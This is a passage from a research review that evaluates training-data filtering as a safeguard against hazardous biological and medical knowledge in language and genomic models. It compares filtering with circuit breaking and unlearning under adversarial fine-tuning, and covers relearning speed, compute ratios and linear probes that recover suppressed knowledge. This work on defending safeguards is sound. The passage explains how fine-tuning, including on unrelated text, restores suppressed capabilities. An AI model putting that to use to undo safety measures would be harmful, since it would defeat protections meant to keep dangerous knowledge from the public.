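O'Brien and colleagues report that a small amount of fine-tuning returned the circuit-broken model's score to the baseline's level. The filtered models' scores also rose, but were still noticeably below the baseline at the end of the run. The paper lists ten earlier studies for comparison, which tested safeguards for between 8 and 3,000 steps. Safeguards in the literature had usually failed within several hundred steps.

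The result for the filtered models is much more informative alongside that for the circuit-broken models, which had learned the material in pretraining and quickly recovered it when fine-tuned on the papers. Because fine-tuning worked there, the researchers could rule out that their test was too weak to reveal hidden knowledge when the same training produced no such jump in the filtered models. They could rule this out only for the kind of hiding that circuit breaking does.

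A rise in a filtered model's score is weak evidence by itself that the model already had the knowledge, because the papers contain answers to some of the questions, and a model that began with no relevant knowledge could have learned them during the run. Only the shape of the rise, an early jump or a slow climb, can help distinguish recovery from learning, and that inference depends on the premise about speed.

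O'Brien and colleagues also use "tamper-resistant" in a weaker sense than the word may suggest. Filtering qualifies if the model's score stays below the unfiltered baseline's after fine-tuning. The strong-filter model began 8.5 points below the baseline on the robust questions, so it could have regained eight points and still qualified. They distinguish this from robustness, and do not expect filtering to withstand arbitrary amounts of good training text. The University of Oxford press release dropped that distinction when it extended its claim of safety to further training, which had raised the scores.

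### Training on text about other things

O'Brien and colleagues then repeated the procedure with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. The circuit-broken models' scores on the biology questions still rose rapidly, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

This is cleaner evidence than the first test because the training text contained almost nothing relevant to the questions. When a model trains on biology papers, its gains could come from recovered or newly learned knowledge, and researchers have to guess which from how fast the score rises. With unrelated articles, they only need to check whether it rises. The filtered models trained on the same articles and gained nothing, so the circuit-broken models' recovery can't be explained by any biology in the articles or by general practice at reading.

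In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found the same contrast in a setting where they could define exactly what a model should have forgotten. They trained small image classifiers, then used a range of unlearning methods to try to make them forget chosen training pictures. In one experiment, these were unusual pictures of aeroplanes. The classifiers got about half of them right after unlearning, and many got nearly all of them right after fine-tuning only on other pictures.

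The researchers also trained a classifier from scratch without the chosen pictures. It too got about half of them right, presumably because it had learned what aeroplanes look like from other examples. The same fine-tuning left its score at 50%. Before the fine-tuning, nobody could have told from the score which classifiers had seen the pictures.

The contrast disappeared when the chosen pictures were typical. A classifier will recognise an ordinary aeroplane even if that picture was not in its training data, so training on the picture adds nothing that could later be forgotten. If the same holds for language models, unrelated training can reveal stored biology knowledge only where the answers are hard to infer from the rest of the model's training data.

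An unchanged score is weaker evidence than a rise, because some kinds of suppression may survive unrelated training. Siddiqui and colleagues noticed that unlearning lasted longer when it had moved a model's parameters further from their original values, so they designed methods that move them further still. If a model treated this way showed no recovery, that would not prove it had lost the knowledge.

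Suppression is an unlikely explanation for the filtered Deep Ignorance models because no step after pretraining trained them to withhold knowledge, so unrelated training had no safeguard to weaken. This argument relies on the record of the training data, and the WikiText result is consistent with it.

Neither result explains why the filtered models scored nine points above chance on the robust questions before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning tests for knowledge that a model does not show in its ordinary answers, and it can't establish whether those answers come from knowledge or good guessing.

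### An exception, and the authors' own limits

The filtered models were not the most resistant in one test, which changed the models' internal activations. This change raised multiple-choice scores but not cloze scores, and O'Brien and colleagues attribute the rise to better guessing.

Their explanation is plausible. The researchers fitted the change to a few dozen practice questions, so it could easily encode a preference for long or detailed options, which would help on hundreds of other questions but only when the options are shown. The cloze result doesn't rule out hidden knowledge, though. Ordinary unfiltered models also lose much of their margin above chance in that format, so a small amount of recovered knowledge might not show up.

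O'Brien and colleagues say that attempts to bring out a model's knowledge give only a lower bound on what the best attempt would achieve, and they think other methods would likely work better on their models. They tested models of only one size, in one domain, and without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

They also call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, since someone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time, and point to the cost of building WMDP and its collections of papers. But they acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection relates to how much a model learns from it.

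In an appendix to the paper, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models from another project, each with 1.7 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests. One had been trained on data without toxic and otherwise harmful text, but it was only slightly harder to change than the other. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as a willingness to comply, which do not depend on particular facts. If they are right, a model can acquire a behaviour quickly even when its developers removed examples of it from the training data, because the behaviour requires little training.

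### Why stored information does not fix the speed

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the premise in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the amount of information in a released model does not determine how fast somebody can retrain it, and two of their examples use models small enough for readers to check the claim by hand.

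Suppose the input *x* is either 1 or −1, the right answer is always the same as the input, and the model predicts *a* times *x*. Its developers release it with *a* = 0. It then predicts zero whatever the input, so its predictions contain no information about the right answer. The loss on every example is

$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

and a single training step of size 1 takes *a* from 0 to 1, where the loss is zero. The model had none of the knowledge and acquired all of it in one step. This was possible because the input already contained the answer, and the model only had to learn to pass it on.

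A second example keeps the information fixed and changes the recovery time. The model is now a single number, starting at zero. At some point in training it sees one hazardous example, whose answer is either +1 or −1, and all its other examples are safe ones whose answer is 0. If *k* safe examples follow the hazardous one and each training step has size η (between 0 and 1), the number ends up as

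$$\theta = \pm\,\eta(1-\eta)^{k}$$

Each safe example shrinks the number without changing its sign, so anyone who inspects the model can still read off the hazardous answer exactly. But the model's behaviour depends on the size of the number. The more safe examples follow the hazardous one, the closer the prediction is to zero and the longer relearning takes, even though the model stores the same fact in each case.

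The general argument concerns ways of writing down the same model. Two sets of parameters can produce identical outputs for every possible input, so the outputs of both contain the same information. But training works on the parameters, and the same training can change the answers of one version quickly and those of the other slowly. Suppose a developer promises that anyone retraining the model will need at least *B* steps, and bases the promise only on information that all the equivalent versions share. The promise then has to hold for the fastest version:

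$$B \le \inf_{v}\, \tau(v)$$

where τ(*v*) is the number of steps that version *v* needs.

These arguments show that the premise cannot be a general rule. The paper also tests whether it misleads in practice, in one small experiment with a language model that sorted news articles. After an unlearning procedure removed two of its categories, the model took an average of 252 updates (training steps) to relearn them. A version that had never been trained on the news categories took 75. If relearning speed measured stored knowledge, the model that had once learned the categories should have been faster. The comparison is not fair, because the second model was also far worse at the categories the first had kept. But it shows that an unlearning procedure can leave a model slower to learn something than a model that was never taught it.

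*DETER* reports a similar result for filtered models. At the largest size tested, a filtered model that was also trained against medical text during pretraining needed about 20 times as much medical text to catch up with the unfiltered baseline as a model that was only filtered. The paper leaves open whether the slower models had less residual knowledge or had organised it differently.

Researchers can avoid relying on recovery speed by testing for answers that the retraining material doesn't contain, as the split-facts test did for unlearned models. The WikiText comparison does this too.

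### The Deep Ignorance models in equivalent forms

Rosati and colleagues also tested the Deep Ignorance models. They made an equivalent version of both the unfiltered baseline and the strong-filter model. Each new version gave the same answers as its original but responded differently to training. They then fine-tuned all four models on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions and kept another 100 for testing. The table gives the final accuracies, averaged over three runs, and the median number of updates before a model first reached 60% on the training questions.

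| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, faster form | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slower form | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

When both models were in their original forms, the unfiltered one did better on every measure. The faster form of the filtered model caught up with the original unfiltered model on the training questions, and the slower form of the unfiltered model fell behind the original filtered model on speed and on the held-out questions. In the introduction, Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported is "simply artifacts" of how the models happened to be written down. Later they say the conclusion concerns "these runs and budget", and in the discussion they say their result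 limits what information alone can guarantee, not how useful filtering is. The later statements fit the evidence much better.

The slower unfiltered model is the most useful case for judging whether slow recovery shows missing knowledge. It was trained on all the biology that the filter removed, yet it took at least 225 updates to reach 60% in each of its three runs, while the original filtered model never took more than 175. An evaluator who knew only these speeds would have wrongly concluded that the unfiltered model was the one that lacked the knowledge.

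Even so, slow learning may not fully explain the slower model's result. Rewriting does not change a model's answers, so before training it should have scored about the same as the original, which got 52.8% on the full set of questions. After training, it scored 42.7% on the held-out questions. Chance could account for some of that drop, since a sample of 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points (own calculation). More likely, the training damaged the model before it began to help. Speed would still be a poor measure of knowledge, but for a different reason from the one in the theory.

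The claim that the gap vanished is weaker, because it rests on questions the models had just trained on, where a high score partly reflects how fast a model memorises answers. On the held-out questions, the faster filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one. With 100 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points if the two scores are independent, so the test can't distinguish a closed gap from one nearly as wide as before. The reversal on the held-out questions was 2.6 points, or about three questions (own calculations). Running each version three times does not reduce this error, because every run used the same 100 questions.

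The comparison was also uneven, because Rosati and colleagues put the filtered model into a form that fine-tunes faster and the unfiltered model into one that fine-tunes slower. They report no faster form of the unfiltered model. They argue that a guarantee has to hold for the fastest version of a model, so a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each, and the gap might well reopen.

The held-out scores also don't show that the filtered model recovered any biology. The researchers used the full set of questions, including the 405 that O'Brien and colleagues had set aside as open to shortcuts. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the full set, about what the filtered model reached in its original form. In its faster form it reached 54.0%, but Llama 3.3 70B had scored 54.7% without seeing the questions. A model can easily learn such shortcuts by training on more than a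 thousand WMDP questions. Results on the robust questions, or in cloze form, would have been much easier to interpret.

The runs were also shorter than the original tests and used different material. Each model trained for 293 updates on exam questions, seeing almost every question once, while O'Brien and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps on scientific papers. An advantage that appears or disappears within 293 updates on exam questions may be weak evidence of what happens over a run 34 times as long on ordinary text (own calculation). Rosati and colleagues did not include a circuit-broken model either, so they did not test whether rewriting could make suppressed knowledge look absent, or the reverse.

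O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In 2025, they had invited other researchers to look for situations in which filtering is less tamper-resistant than their experiments suggest. The challenge from Rosati and colleagues is a good reason not to treat 10,000 steps of slow recovery as a measurement of how much a filtered model knows. Rosati and colleagues did not repeat the test with unrelated training, so the contrast found there still stands. In principle, an equivalent form of a model could also slow the return of knowledge under unrelated training, but only if the model already had that knowledge.

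## Models trained without medical or biological text: written answers and lost training compute

Few research groups can afford to train a 7-billion-parameter model several times to settle a dispute about filtering, and much smaller models learn too little about weapons to show whether a filter worked. Researchers can instead filter out a harmless subject that small models do learn. Rathi and Radford removed medical text, explaining that they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Shilov and colleagues, whose models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, removed biology from their Wikipedia training data.

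Testing filters on a harmless subject such as medicine has other advantages. Medical schools and licensing boards have already written the exams, and researchers can publish their models' answers. Medicine is also closely related to biology, and a good filter for medical text should keep biology text, much as a filter for hazardous virology should keep most virology text.

Medicine is an imperfect substitute for a hazardous subject because it is a huge field that appears throughout ordinary writing. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, which Shilov and colleagues think is probably a larger share than a real hazardous subject would have. So although these studies are good evidence of how filtering behaves, they only weakly support the claim that any particular filter for hazardous text has worked.

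Even medical tests were almost too hard for Rathi and Radford's models. Those with 1.8 billion parameters did badly after training on ordinary web text, so Rathi and Radford switched to a more educational selection. They also based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in the exams they planned to use. The definition covers symptoms, treatments and human physiology but leaves out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. A low score on those exams therefore doesn't show whether a model lacks knowledge of the omitted topics. The same limit applies to the WMDP-based filters in Deep Ignorance.

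### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or deletes whole documents, which works poorly for medical text. About 77% of the documents in Rathi and Radford's training data contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical according to their labels. The filter therefore deleted a lot of non-medical text and missed medical passages in other documents.

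A model can learn more from such passages than one might expect. Rathi and Radford recount that the early language model GPT-2 picked up basic French from short phrases quoted in English documents.

They tried two ways of filtering individual tokens. With masking, the model still reads the medical words in a passage but is never trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical word with a placeholder, so the model never sees the word. They tested both methods, along with document filtering and an unfiltered baseline, at six model sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

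To compare the two kinds of filter fairly, the researchers trained a series of 521-million-parameter models with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When models trained with different kinds of filter were equally bad at predicting medical papers, the token-filtered model was better at predicting biology papers. This is an advantage of token filtering, but it still relies on a classifier to find the words to filter. The token classifier had an F1 score of 0.89 against machine-generated labels that were somewhat noisy.

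### Exam scores near chance

Rathi and Radford gave exams only to their largest models, because the smaller baselines were too weak to show whether filtering had any effect. They first fine-tuned these models on 122,000 multiple-choice questions about science, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. Accuracy on similar held-out questions rose from 23% to 66%, so unfamiliarity with the format is unlikely to explain the exam results.

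The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. They did about as well as the baseline on non-medical questions, except that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. Results were similar with cloze scoring, which the researchers applied before any fine-tuning.

The filtered models here scored near chance in both formats, whereas those in Deep Ignorance scored at chance in cloze form but well above it when they could compare the options. Once models are at chance, an exam is little help in telling whether one filter removed more than another, and written answers separated the filters more clearly.

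### Written answers and the model that graded them

For the free-response test, Rathi and Radford trained the largest models as chatbots and asked them health questions that people commonly type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, judged each reply by answering yes or no to three questions:

- Relevance: does the reply attempt to be at all relevant to the question?
- Coherence: is it fluent English, whether or not it makes logical sense?
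- Correctness: is it factually correct in isolation, whether or not it answers the question?

The paper gives two versions of the result. According to the main text, token filtering made replies 4 times less relevant and coherent than the baseline's, and 10 times less correct. The caption of the figure showing these results gives 3 times for relevance and coherence, and up to 20 times for correctness. The correctness numbers might differ because the caption gives the larger reduction from the two token filters and the text gives a more typical one. That can't explain why the caption's number for relevance and coherence is lower than the text's.

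Neither passage gives the percentages behind the ratios, and when one percentage is close to zero, a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. For example, if the judge accepted 40% of the baseline's replies as correct, a tenfold drop would leave 4% and a twentyfold drop would leave 2%, a difference of 20 replies in every 1,000 (own calculation). Both passages describe a very large drop, but neither ratio should be quoted as a precise measurement.

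The written answers show how the models fail. When Rathi and Radford asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three kinds of filtered model wrote about temperatures, basing their answers on the everyday meaning of "cold". A wrong answer on a multiple-choice test wouldn't have shown whether a model had made this mistake, partly remembered the right answer or guessed.

The drop in coherence is harder to interpret. The judge's instructions define a coherent reply as a fluent one, and a model that lacked only medical facts should still write fluent English. But many replies just repeated one word or phrase. The same models wrote almost as well as the baseline when given non-medical instructions, so the problem is specific to medicine, which fits with missing knowledge. Still, some of the drop in correctness may have occurred because the models could not write a proper sentence about medicine,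 rather than because they wrote sentences with the wrong facts.

The judge could also err in the filtered models' favour. When asked about an eye disease that diabetes can cause, the model trained with masking gave ordinary advice on diet and exercise. Most of this advice is sound, so the judge could mark it correct even though it does not answer the question. On another question, the model trained with removal opened with the same one-word answer as the baseline, then recommended regular lung cleaning. A yes-or-no verdict on that reply depends on how much weight the judge gives to one word that happens to be right. Counting only replies that were both relevant and correct would have avoided the first problem.

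Rathi and Radford report no comparison between the judge and human graders. They also gave the judge no reference answers, whereas Chandak and colleagues provided them, so their graders only had to decide whether two answers matched. Claude Sonnet 4 probably has enough knowledge of common ailments to grade answers without references. On specialised hazardous topics, a judge might lack the knowledge to grade answers or might refuse to grade them, and the resulting errors could be large enough to affect the conclusions.

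### Recognising a subject without knowing it

The filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text. Rathi and Radford fitted linear probes to each model's activations to classify tokens as medical or not. The probes did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on the baseline, and the gap shrank as model size increased. Someone looking for hidden knowledge might take this result as evidence of it, since the activations clearly contain information about medicine.

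But a model can recognise a subject while knowing little about it. Someone who can't read Hungarian can usually tell it from English, but couldn't separate Hungarian recipes from Hungarian obituaries. Rathi and Radford ran a similar test on their smallest models, using papers on neurology and infectious disease. Probes on the token-filtered models were substantially worse than probes on the baseline at telling the two fields apart, though about as good at telling either from non-medical text. The researchers suggest that the filtered models had learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones.

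The same ability made refusals easier to teach. After fine-tuning to decline health questions and answer everything else, the model trained with token removal declined new health questions about twice as often as the baseline, without refusing other requests notably more often. The document-filtered model learned the distinction poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A model can therefore decline medical questions reliably while knowing very little medicine, so neither a refusal nor a successful topic probe shows that a model has medical knowledge. To test for that knowledge, a probe has to recover something that only a model with it could supply, such as the answer to a question.

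### Turning loss into training compute

Exams are of little use for models that would fail them even without a filter. For small models, researchers instead measure loss, which is high when a model predicts text badly. Loss is sensitive to small differences but hard to interpret, because it falls quickly early in training and slowly later. A gap of 0.1 can represent a few minutes of training or several weeks.

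Roland and colleagues convert loss into a compute ratio, the fraction of the baseline's training at which the baseline had the same loss as the model being tested. They developed it to evaluate gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that trains one model with a removable part for each sensitive subject, and they used filtered models as the standard to match. For a given subject,

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{model}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

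Here *L*(*s*) is the baseline's loss on that subject after *s* training steps, and *L*⁻¹ works backwards from a loss to a number of steps. ℓ stands for a model's loss at the end of its own training. To get a smooth curve, the researchers measure the baseline about 100 times during training and fit

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

where *A*, *s*₀ and α are constants chosen to match the measurements.

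Suppose the baseline trains for 50,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 3.0 on medical text. A filtered model finishes at 3.9, which the baseline reached after 1,000 steps. The compute ratio is 1,000/50,000, or 0.02. Rathi and Radford report the inverse of this kind of ratio, a slowdown, which here would be 50-fold.

The conversion also magnifies differences in loss. In the example, a 30% higher loss became a 50-fold slowdown. On a curve of this shape (with *s*₀ set to zero), a 1% error in the filtered model's loss would change the slowdown from 50-fold to about 58-fold (own calculations). Large slowdowns are therefore much less precise than the losses they are calculated from.

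Compute ratios also depend heavily on what a model can learn from the rest of its training data. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories sorted into 48 topics, leaving out some topics. The filtered models had a compute ratio of 0.78 on the missing topics, a slowdown of only about 1.3-fold (own calculation). A model trained without stories about aliens has still seen thousands of others with the same vocabulary and similar plots. In medicine, more of what the baseline model learns comes only from medical text.

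A 50-fold slowdown means that the filtered model predicts medical text as badly as a baseline given a fiftieth of the training. It doesn't measure how much training it would take to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered model already has general language skills, so someone who fine-tunes it only has to teach it the missing subject, not repeat the rest of the baseline's training.

### The 7,000-fold slowdown

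The most quoted figure in Rathi and Radford is a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medical text for the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal. The slowdown was about 30-fold for the document-filtered model of the same size.

They trained a baseline at each of the six sizes and drew a line through the resulting losses, instead of following one baseline through training. Each model received training text in proportion to its size, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. It increased by a factor of (1,816/61)², or roughly 900, from the smallest model to the largest (own calculation).

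A 30-fold slowdown is well within this range, but a 7,000-fold one is outside it. A 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a baseline with about 22 million parameters, trained with about an eighth of the compute used for the smallest baseline. Leaving the parameters that store the vocabulary out of the compute estimate widens the range only to about 2,800-fold (own calculations). The paper calls its method interpolation, which means estimating values between measured points. Its list of models includes one with 13 million parameters, which would be small enough to close the gap, but the text mentions that size only as part of a classifier. The 7,000-fold figure therefore appears to be an extrapolation of the line beyond the last measured point.

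Extending a straight line is risky here. Rathi and Radford plot loss against compute on logarithmic scales, where such curves are often steeper at low compute because no amount of compute brings the loss on real text down to zero. If this curve is too, the straight line exaggerates the slowdown. The trained models support a more modest claim, that on medical text a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with the medical words removed did worse than an ordinary model about a thirtieth of its size.

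The loss may also reflect more than knowledge. A token filter never rewards the model for writing a medical word, so the model may learn to give such words almost no probability anywhere. That alone would make its loss on medical papers very high, regardless of its medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss is somewhat "privileged" by masking, which acts directly on the quantity being measured, and give this as a reason for also using exams and written answers.

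Shilov and colleagues corrected for a similar problem. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), lets biology text change only a small reserved part of the model, which they delete after training. The deletion can make the model give extremely low probabilities to relevant words, so that its loss overstates how much knowledge it has lost. Before measuring the loss, they therefore fitted a bias, which is a fixed adjustment to the model's score for each word. The bias can make a word more likely in general but cannot teach the model when to use it. If the loss is still high after this adjustment, that is better evidence of missing knowledge.

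The correction might matter a great deal. Before any recovery, Rathi and Radford's RMU model had a loss of 10.73 on medical text, about three times that of the token-removal model. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.5 (own calculation). A model that had simply never been trained on medical text would have a much lower loss, and indeed most of the RMU model's excess loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford do not report this correction for any of their models, so nobody knows how much of the 7,000-fold slowdown would remain after it.

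Shilov and colleagues estimated that the baseline could match their filtered models on biology with 4% or 5% of its training compute, a 20- to 25-fold slowdown. Their four baselines covered about a 56-fold range of compute, so these estimates did not require extrapolation. The SGTM estimate did, because 1% of the baseline's compute corresponds to a 100-fold slowdown, which is beyond that range (own calculations).

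By the same conversion, removing only biology articles set the model back by 7% of the baseline's compute on medicine, chemistry and environmental topics. Removing articles on those topics too raised the setback to 67%, but changed the biology result only from 5% to 4%. On general subjects, both filtered models did slightly better than the baseline because other articles had replaced the removed ones.

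The slowdown also depends on when filtering starts. When Rathi and Radford began filtering only after 40% of training, the slowdown shrank by about a factor of ten. A developer who filters only the last stage of the training data should therefore expect a much smaller effect than these headline figures.

### A small, fixed amount of fine-tuning

A model may have a high loss on a subject because it lacks the knowledge or because the knowledge is suppressed. To tell which, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same small sample of text on the forgotten subject and recalculated the compute ratio. In their main experiments, the sample was 512 passages, or about half a million tokens. For an 800-million-parameter model, that was 1.3% of the text on the subject in the baseline's training data. The researchers trained each model on the passages up to 200 times and kept its best result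 on text it had not seen.

Such a small sample should be enough to undo suppression but not to teach a subject. The table gives the results for the models trained on children's stories, where the sample was 128 passages. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the text it should forget. The last column is the report's own calculation.

| Model | Compute ratio before | Compute ratio after | Share of the gap to the baseline closed |
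|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| Unlearned with MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |

The unlearned model almost caught up with the baseline, as expected if the knowledge was still there. The filtered model also improved a good deal, but these figures don't show how much of its gain came from new learning and how much from practice with a familiar kind of story. Without the filtered model for comparison, a rise from 0.84 to 0.98 would be hard to interpret.

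Roland and colleagues describe the test as a model of a limited adversary, and expect even filtered models to recover partly if somebody uses much more data. The fixed sample also complicates their finding that larger filtered models recover less. Half a million tokens was about 22% of the virology text in the smallest baseline's training data, but only 0.2% of that in the largest's (own calculations). The largest models therefore in effect got a much weaker test, and the researchers say they expected recovery to shrink for this reason. The smaller recovery may be good news for defenders if attackers have only a fixed amount of text, but it is not evidence that the knowledge is more thoroughly absent from larger models.

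### Why the relearning figures differ

Researchers can also fine-tune each model until it matches the baseline and count the tokens this takes. Shilov and colleagues counted 13 million tokens for RMU, 85 million for the narrower filter, and 92 million for the wider one.

Wikipedia's biology articles contained about 137 million tokens, so to catch up, the two filtered models needed training on 62% and 67% as much biology text as the baseline's training data contained, while the RMU model needed less than 10% (own calculations). This suggests that the filtered models were learning the subject rather than recovering knowledge they already had. The difference between the two filters is much less certain. The models caught up after 325 and 350 training steps, and if the researchers checked progress every 25 steps, which seems likely from the round numbers, they caught up only one check apart.

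Several studies have summarised such results as how many times longer the protection from filtering lasts than the protection from a post-training safeguard. The table lists the published figures, along with two for Shilov and colleagues that were calculated for this report from the token counts.

| Study and filter | Safeguard compared | What counts as recovery | Filtering's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
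| Rathi and Radford, documents | RMU | Baseline's loss on medical papers | 1.5-fold |
| Rathi and Radford, token masking | RMU | Same | 3-fold |
| Rathi and Radford, token removal | RMU | Same | 13-fold |
| Shilov and colleagues, biology articles | RMU | Baseline's loss on biology articles | 6.5-fold |
| Shilov and colleagues, related subjects too | RMU | Same | 7-fold |
| Deep Ignorance, documents | Circuit breaking and earlier safeguards | Baseline's accuracy on WMDP biology | Over 10-fold |

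Document filtering, the kind developers are most likely to use, had an advantage over RMU of only 1.5-fold in one study and 6.5-fold in another, although both studies used the baseline's loss as the endpoint. The six figures in the column therefore can't be treated as repeats of one measurement, and they don't support the conclusion that filtering is about ten times as robust as unlearning.

Part of the reason is probably the training data. Wikipedia covers biology in dedicated articles, so removing them removes much of the subject. Medicine is scattered through educational web pages, and Rathi and Radford's document filter left many of these fragments in the data. A model trained on them starts closer to the baseline.

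The safeguard used for comparison affects the ratio just as much. If researchers apply RMU poorly, their model recovers sooner and filtering looks better by comparison. The ratio also depends on model size. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, RMU lost robustness faster than filtering did as models grew, so researchers cannot apply a ratio from a model with 254 million parameters to one with 1.8 billion.

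In Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to questions rather than loss. Their filtered models had still not caught up when training stopped at 10,000 steps, so the reported "over 10-fold" is a lower limit. Rathi and Radford cite it as 10-fold, which makes it look more like their own results than it is.

An advantage measured in loss can also disappear on other tests. In *DETER*, models trained against medical text during pretraining resisted fine-tuning much longer than token-filtered models, as measured by loss, but the two kinds of model had converged in performance on medical tasks by the end of fine-tuning.

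Recovery speed is an unreliable measure of stored knowledge, as the dispute over Deep Ignorance showed. These ratios are most useful within one study, where the models share the same training data, fine-tuning text and threshold for recovery. The most informative comparison in the table is between Rathi and Radford's three filters, because it doesn't depend on RMU. Recovery took nearly nine times as long after token removal as after document filtering on the same text (own calculation), so how thoroughly a filter removes a subject can matter more than whether a developer filters at all.

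## Evo 2: a genomic model in which probes found what output tests missed

DNA is easier to filter than text because a record in a genetic database normally names the organism the sequence came from. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, could therefore leave an entire class of viruses out of the training data. The model made poor predictions about those viruses, which its developers took as a sign that the exclusion had worked. Other researchers then fitted linear probes to the model's activations and got better predictions. They concluded that the model had already contained the knowledge, but their results can't establish that.

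### What a genomic model does

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written as the letters A, C, G and T. Developers train genomic models to predict the next letter of a sequence, much as they train language models to predict the next word. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes a model trained on about 9 trillion letters from every major branch of life. The team, from the Arc Institute (a research organisation in California), the chip company NVIDIA and several universities, released Evo 2 for anyone to download.

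Evo 2 can't answer exam questions, so researchers look at the probability it assigns to a sequence. Evolution tends to remove damaging mutations, which makes them rare in the training data. A good model should therefore assign a lower probability to a damaged gene than to a working one. Brixi and colleagues compared these probabilities with laboratory measurements of what mutations do. This is an output test, like reading the probabilities that a language model assigns to the letters A to D.

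The training data included viruses that infect bacteria but excluded those that infect animals, plants or fungi. Evo 2 was competitive with leading protein models on bacterial and human proteins. But Brixi and colleagues found no correlation between its predictions and the measurements for proteins from viruses that infect people, which they called consistent with the exclusions "having the intended effect".

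The good results on other proteins show that the test can detect knowledge when a model has it. But viral proteins might be hard for any model of this kind, so the results don't show how much the filter removed. A comparison with a version of Evo 2 trained on the full data would settle that, but none appears to have been published.

### Better predictions from the activations

Wei, Che and colleagues tested the version of Evo 2 with about 7 billion parameters in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (October 2025). The team included researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, all of which had worked on WMDP. They used two tasks, each comparing predictions with a different kind of laboratory measurement. The table gives the correlations between predictions and measurements, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The figures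 for Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, were calculated for this report from the published percentage differences.

| Method | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2's outputs | 0.034 | not reported |
| Evo 2's outputs after further training | 0.164 | not reported |
| Linear probe on the original Evo 2 | 0.159 | up to 0.46 |
| Linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.10 | about 0.26 |

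The 0.034 is weaker than it looks because it averages the absolute values of 16 correlations, and random scores would average about 0.015 by the same method (own calculation). Further training on viruses of the excluded class raised the figure almost fivefold, to 0.164, but that still accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how the measurements rank (own calculation).

Brixi and colleagues had warned that further training might undo the exclusion, so the result in the second row was not very surprising. The third row is harder to reconcile with their account, because the probe did as well as the retrained model's outputs without any further training of Evo 2. Wei and colleagues also note that the probe did about as well as a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. But that comparison is between a probe on one model and the outputs of a different kind of model,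 and the protein model scored low, so matching it took little knowledge.

In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a blog post about the study, Wei, Siegel and Henderson make the strong claim that the dangerous knowledge "was never truly gone". They also call Evo 2's predictions too modest and unreliable for easy misuse, and note that the second task covers only one type of virus.

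### Where a probe's answer comes from

A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's activations by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = w^{\top} h(x) + b$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of activations when the model reads the sequence *x*, and *ŷ* is the predicted measurement. Researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit examples with known measurements. The output test in the first row of the table used no such examples, but the probe on the first task was fitted to 5,600 of them. Fitting the probe therefore used a good deal of information about the answers that Evo 2 was not given.

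A probe can therefore succeed either because the model contains the relevant knowledge or because the probe learned the task from its labelled examples. For example, a model trained without any text about chess might still represent how many white and black pieces are in a diagram. A probe trained on those representations, with each diagram labelled with the eventual winner, could learn that the side with more pieces usually wins. It would then predict the winners of new games fairly well even though the model contains no knowledge of chess, because the probe learned the link between piece counts and winning from the labels.

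The same thing can happen with DNA, because the model's input sequence helps determine the measurement. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting leaked test questions, summarises earlier findings that a flexible enough probe can recover any property computable from the input. A linear probe is much less flexible, but it can still use any information that the model represents in a linearly readable form.

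On the second task, the probe was fitted to 37 labelled examples, using 4,096 activations in each layer. With that many weights, it could have fitted any 37 values perfectly, even random ones, so only its performance on the 332 examples kept for testing can show whether it found a real pattern.

### Controls for what the probe has learned

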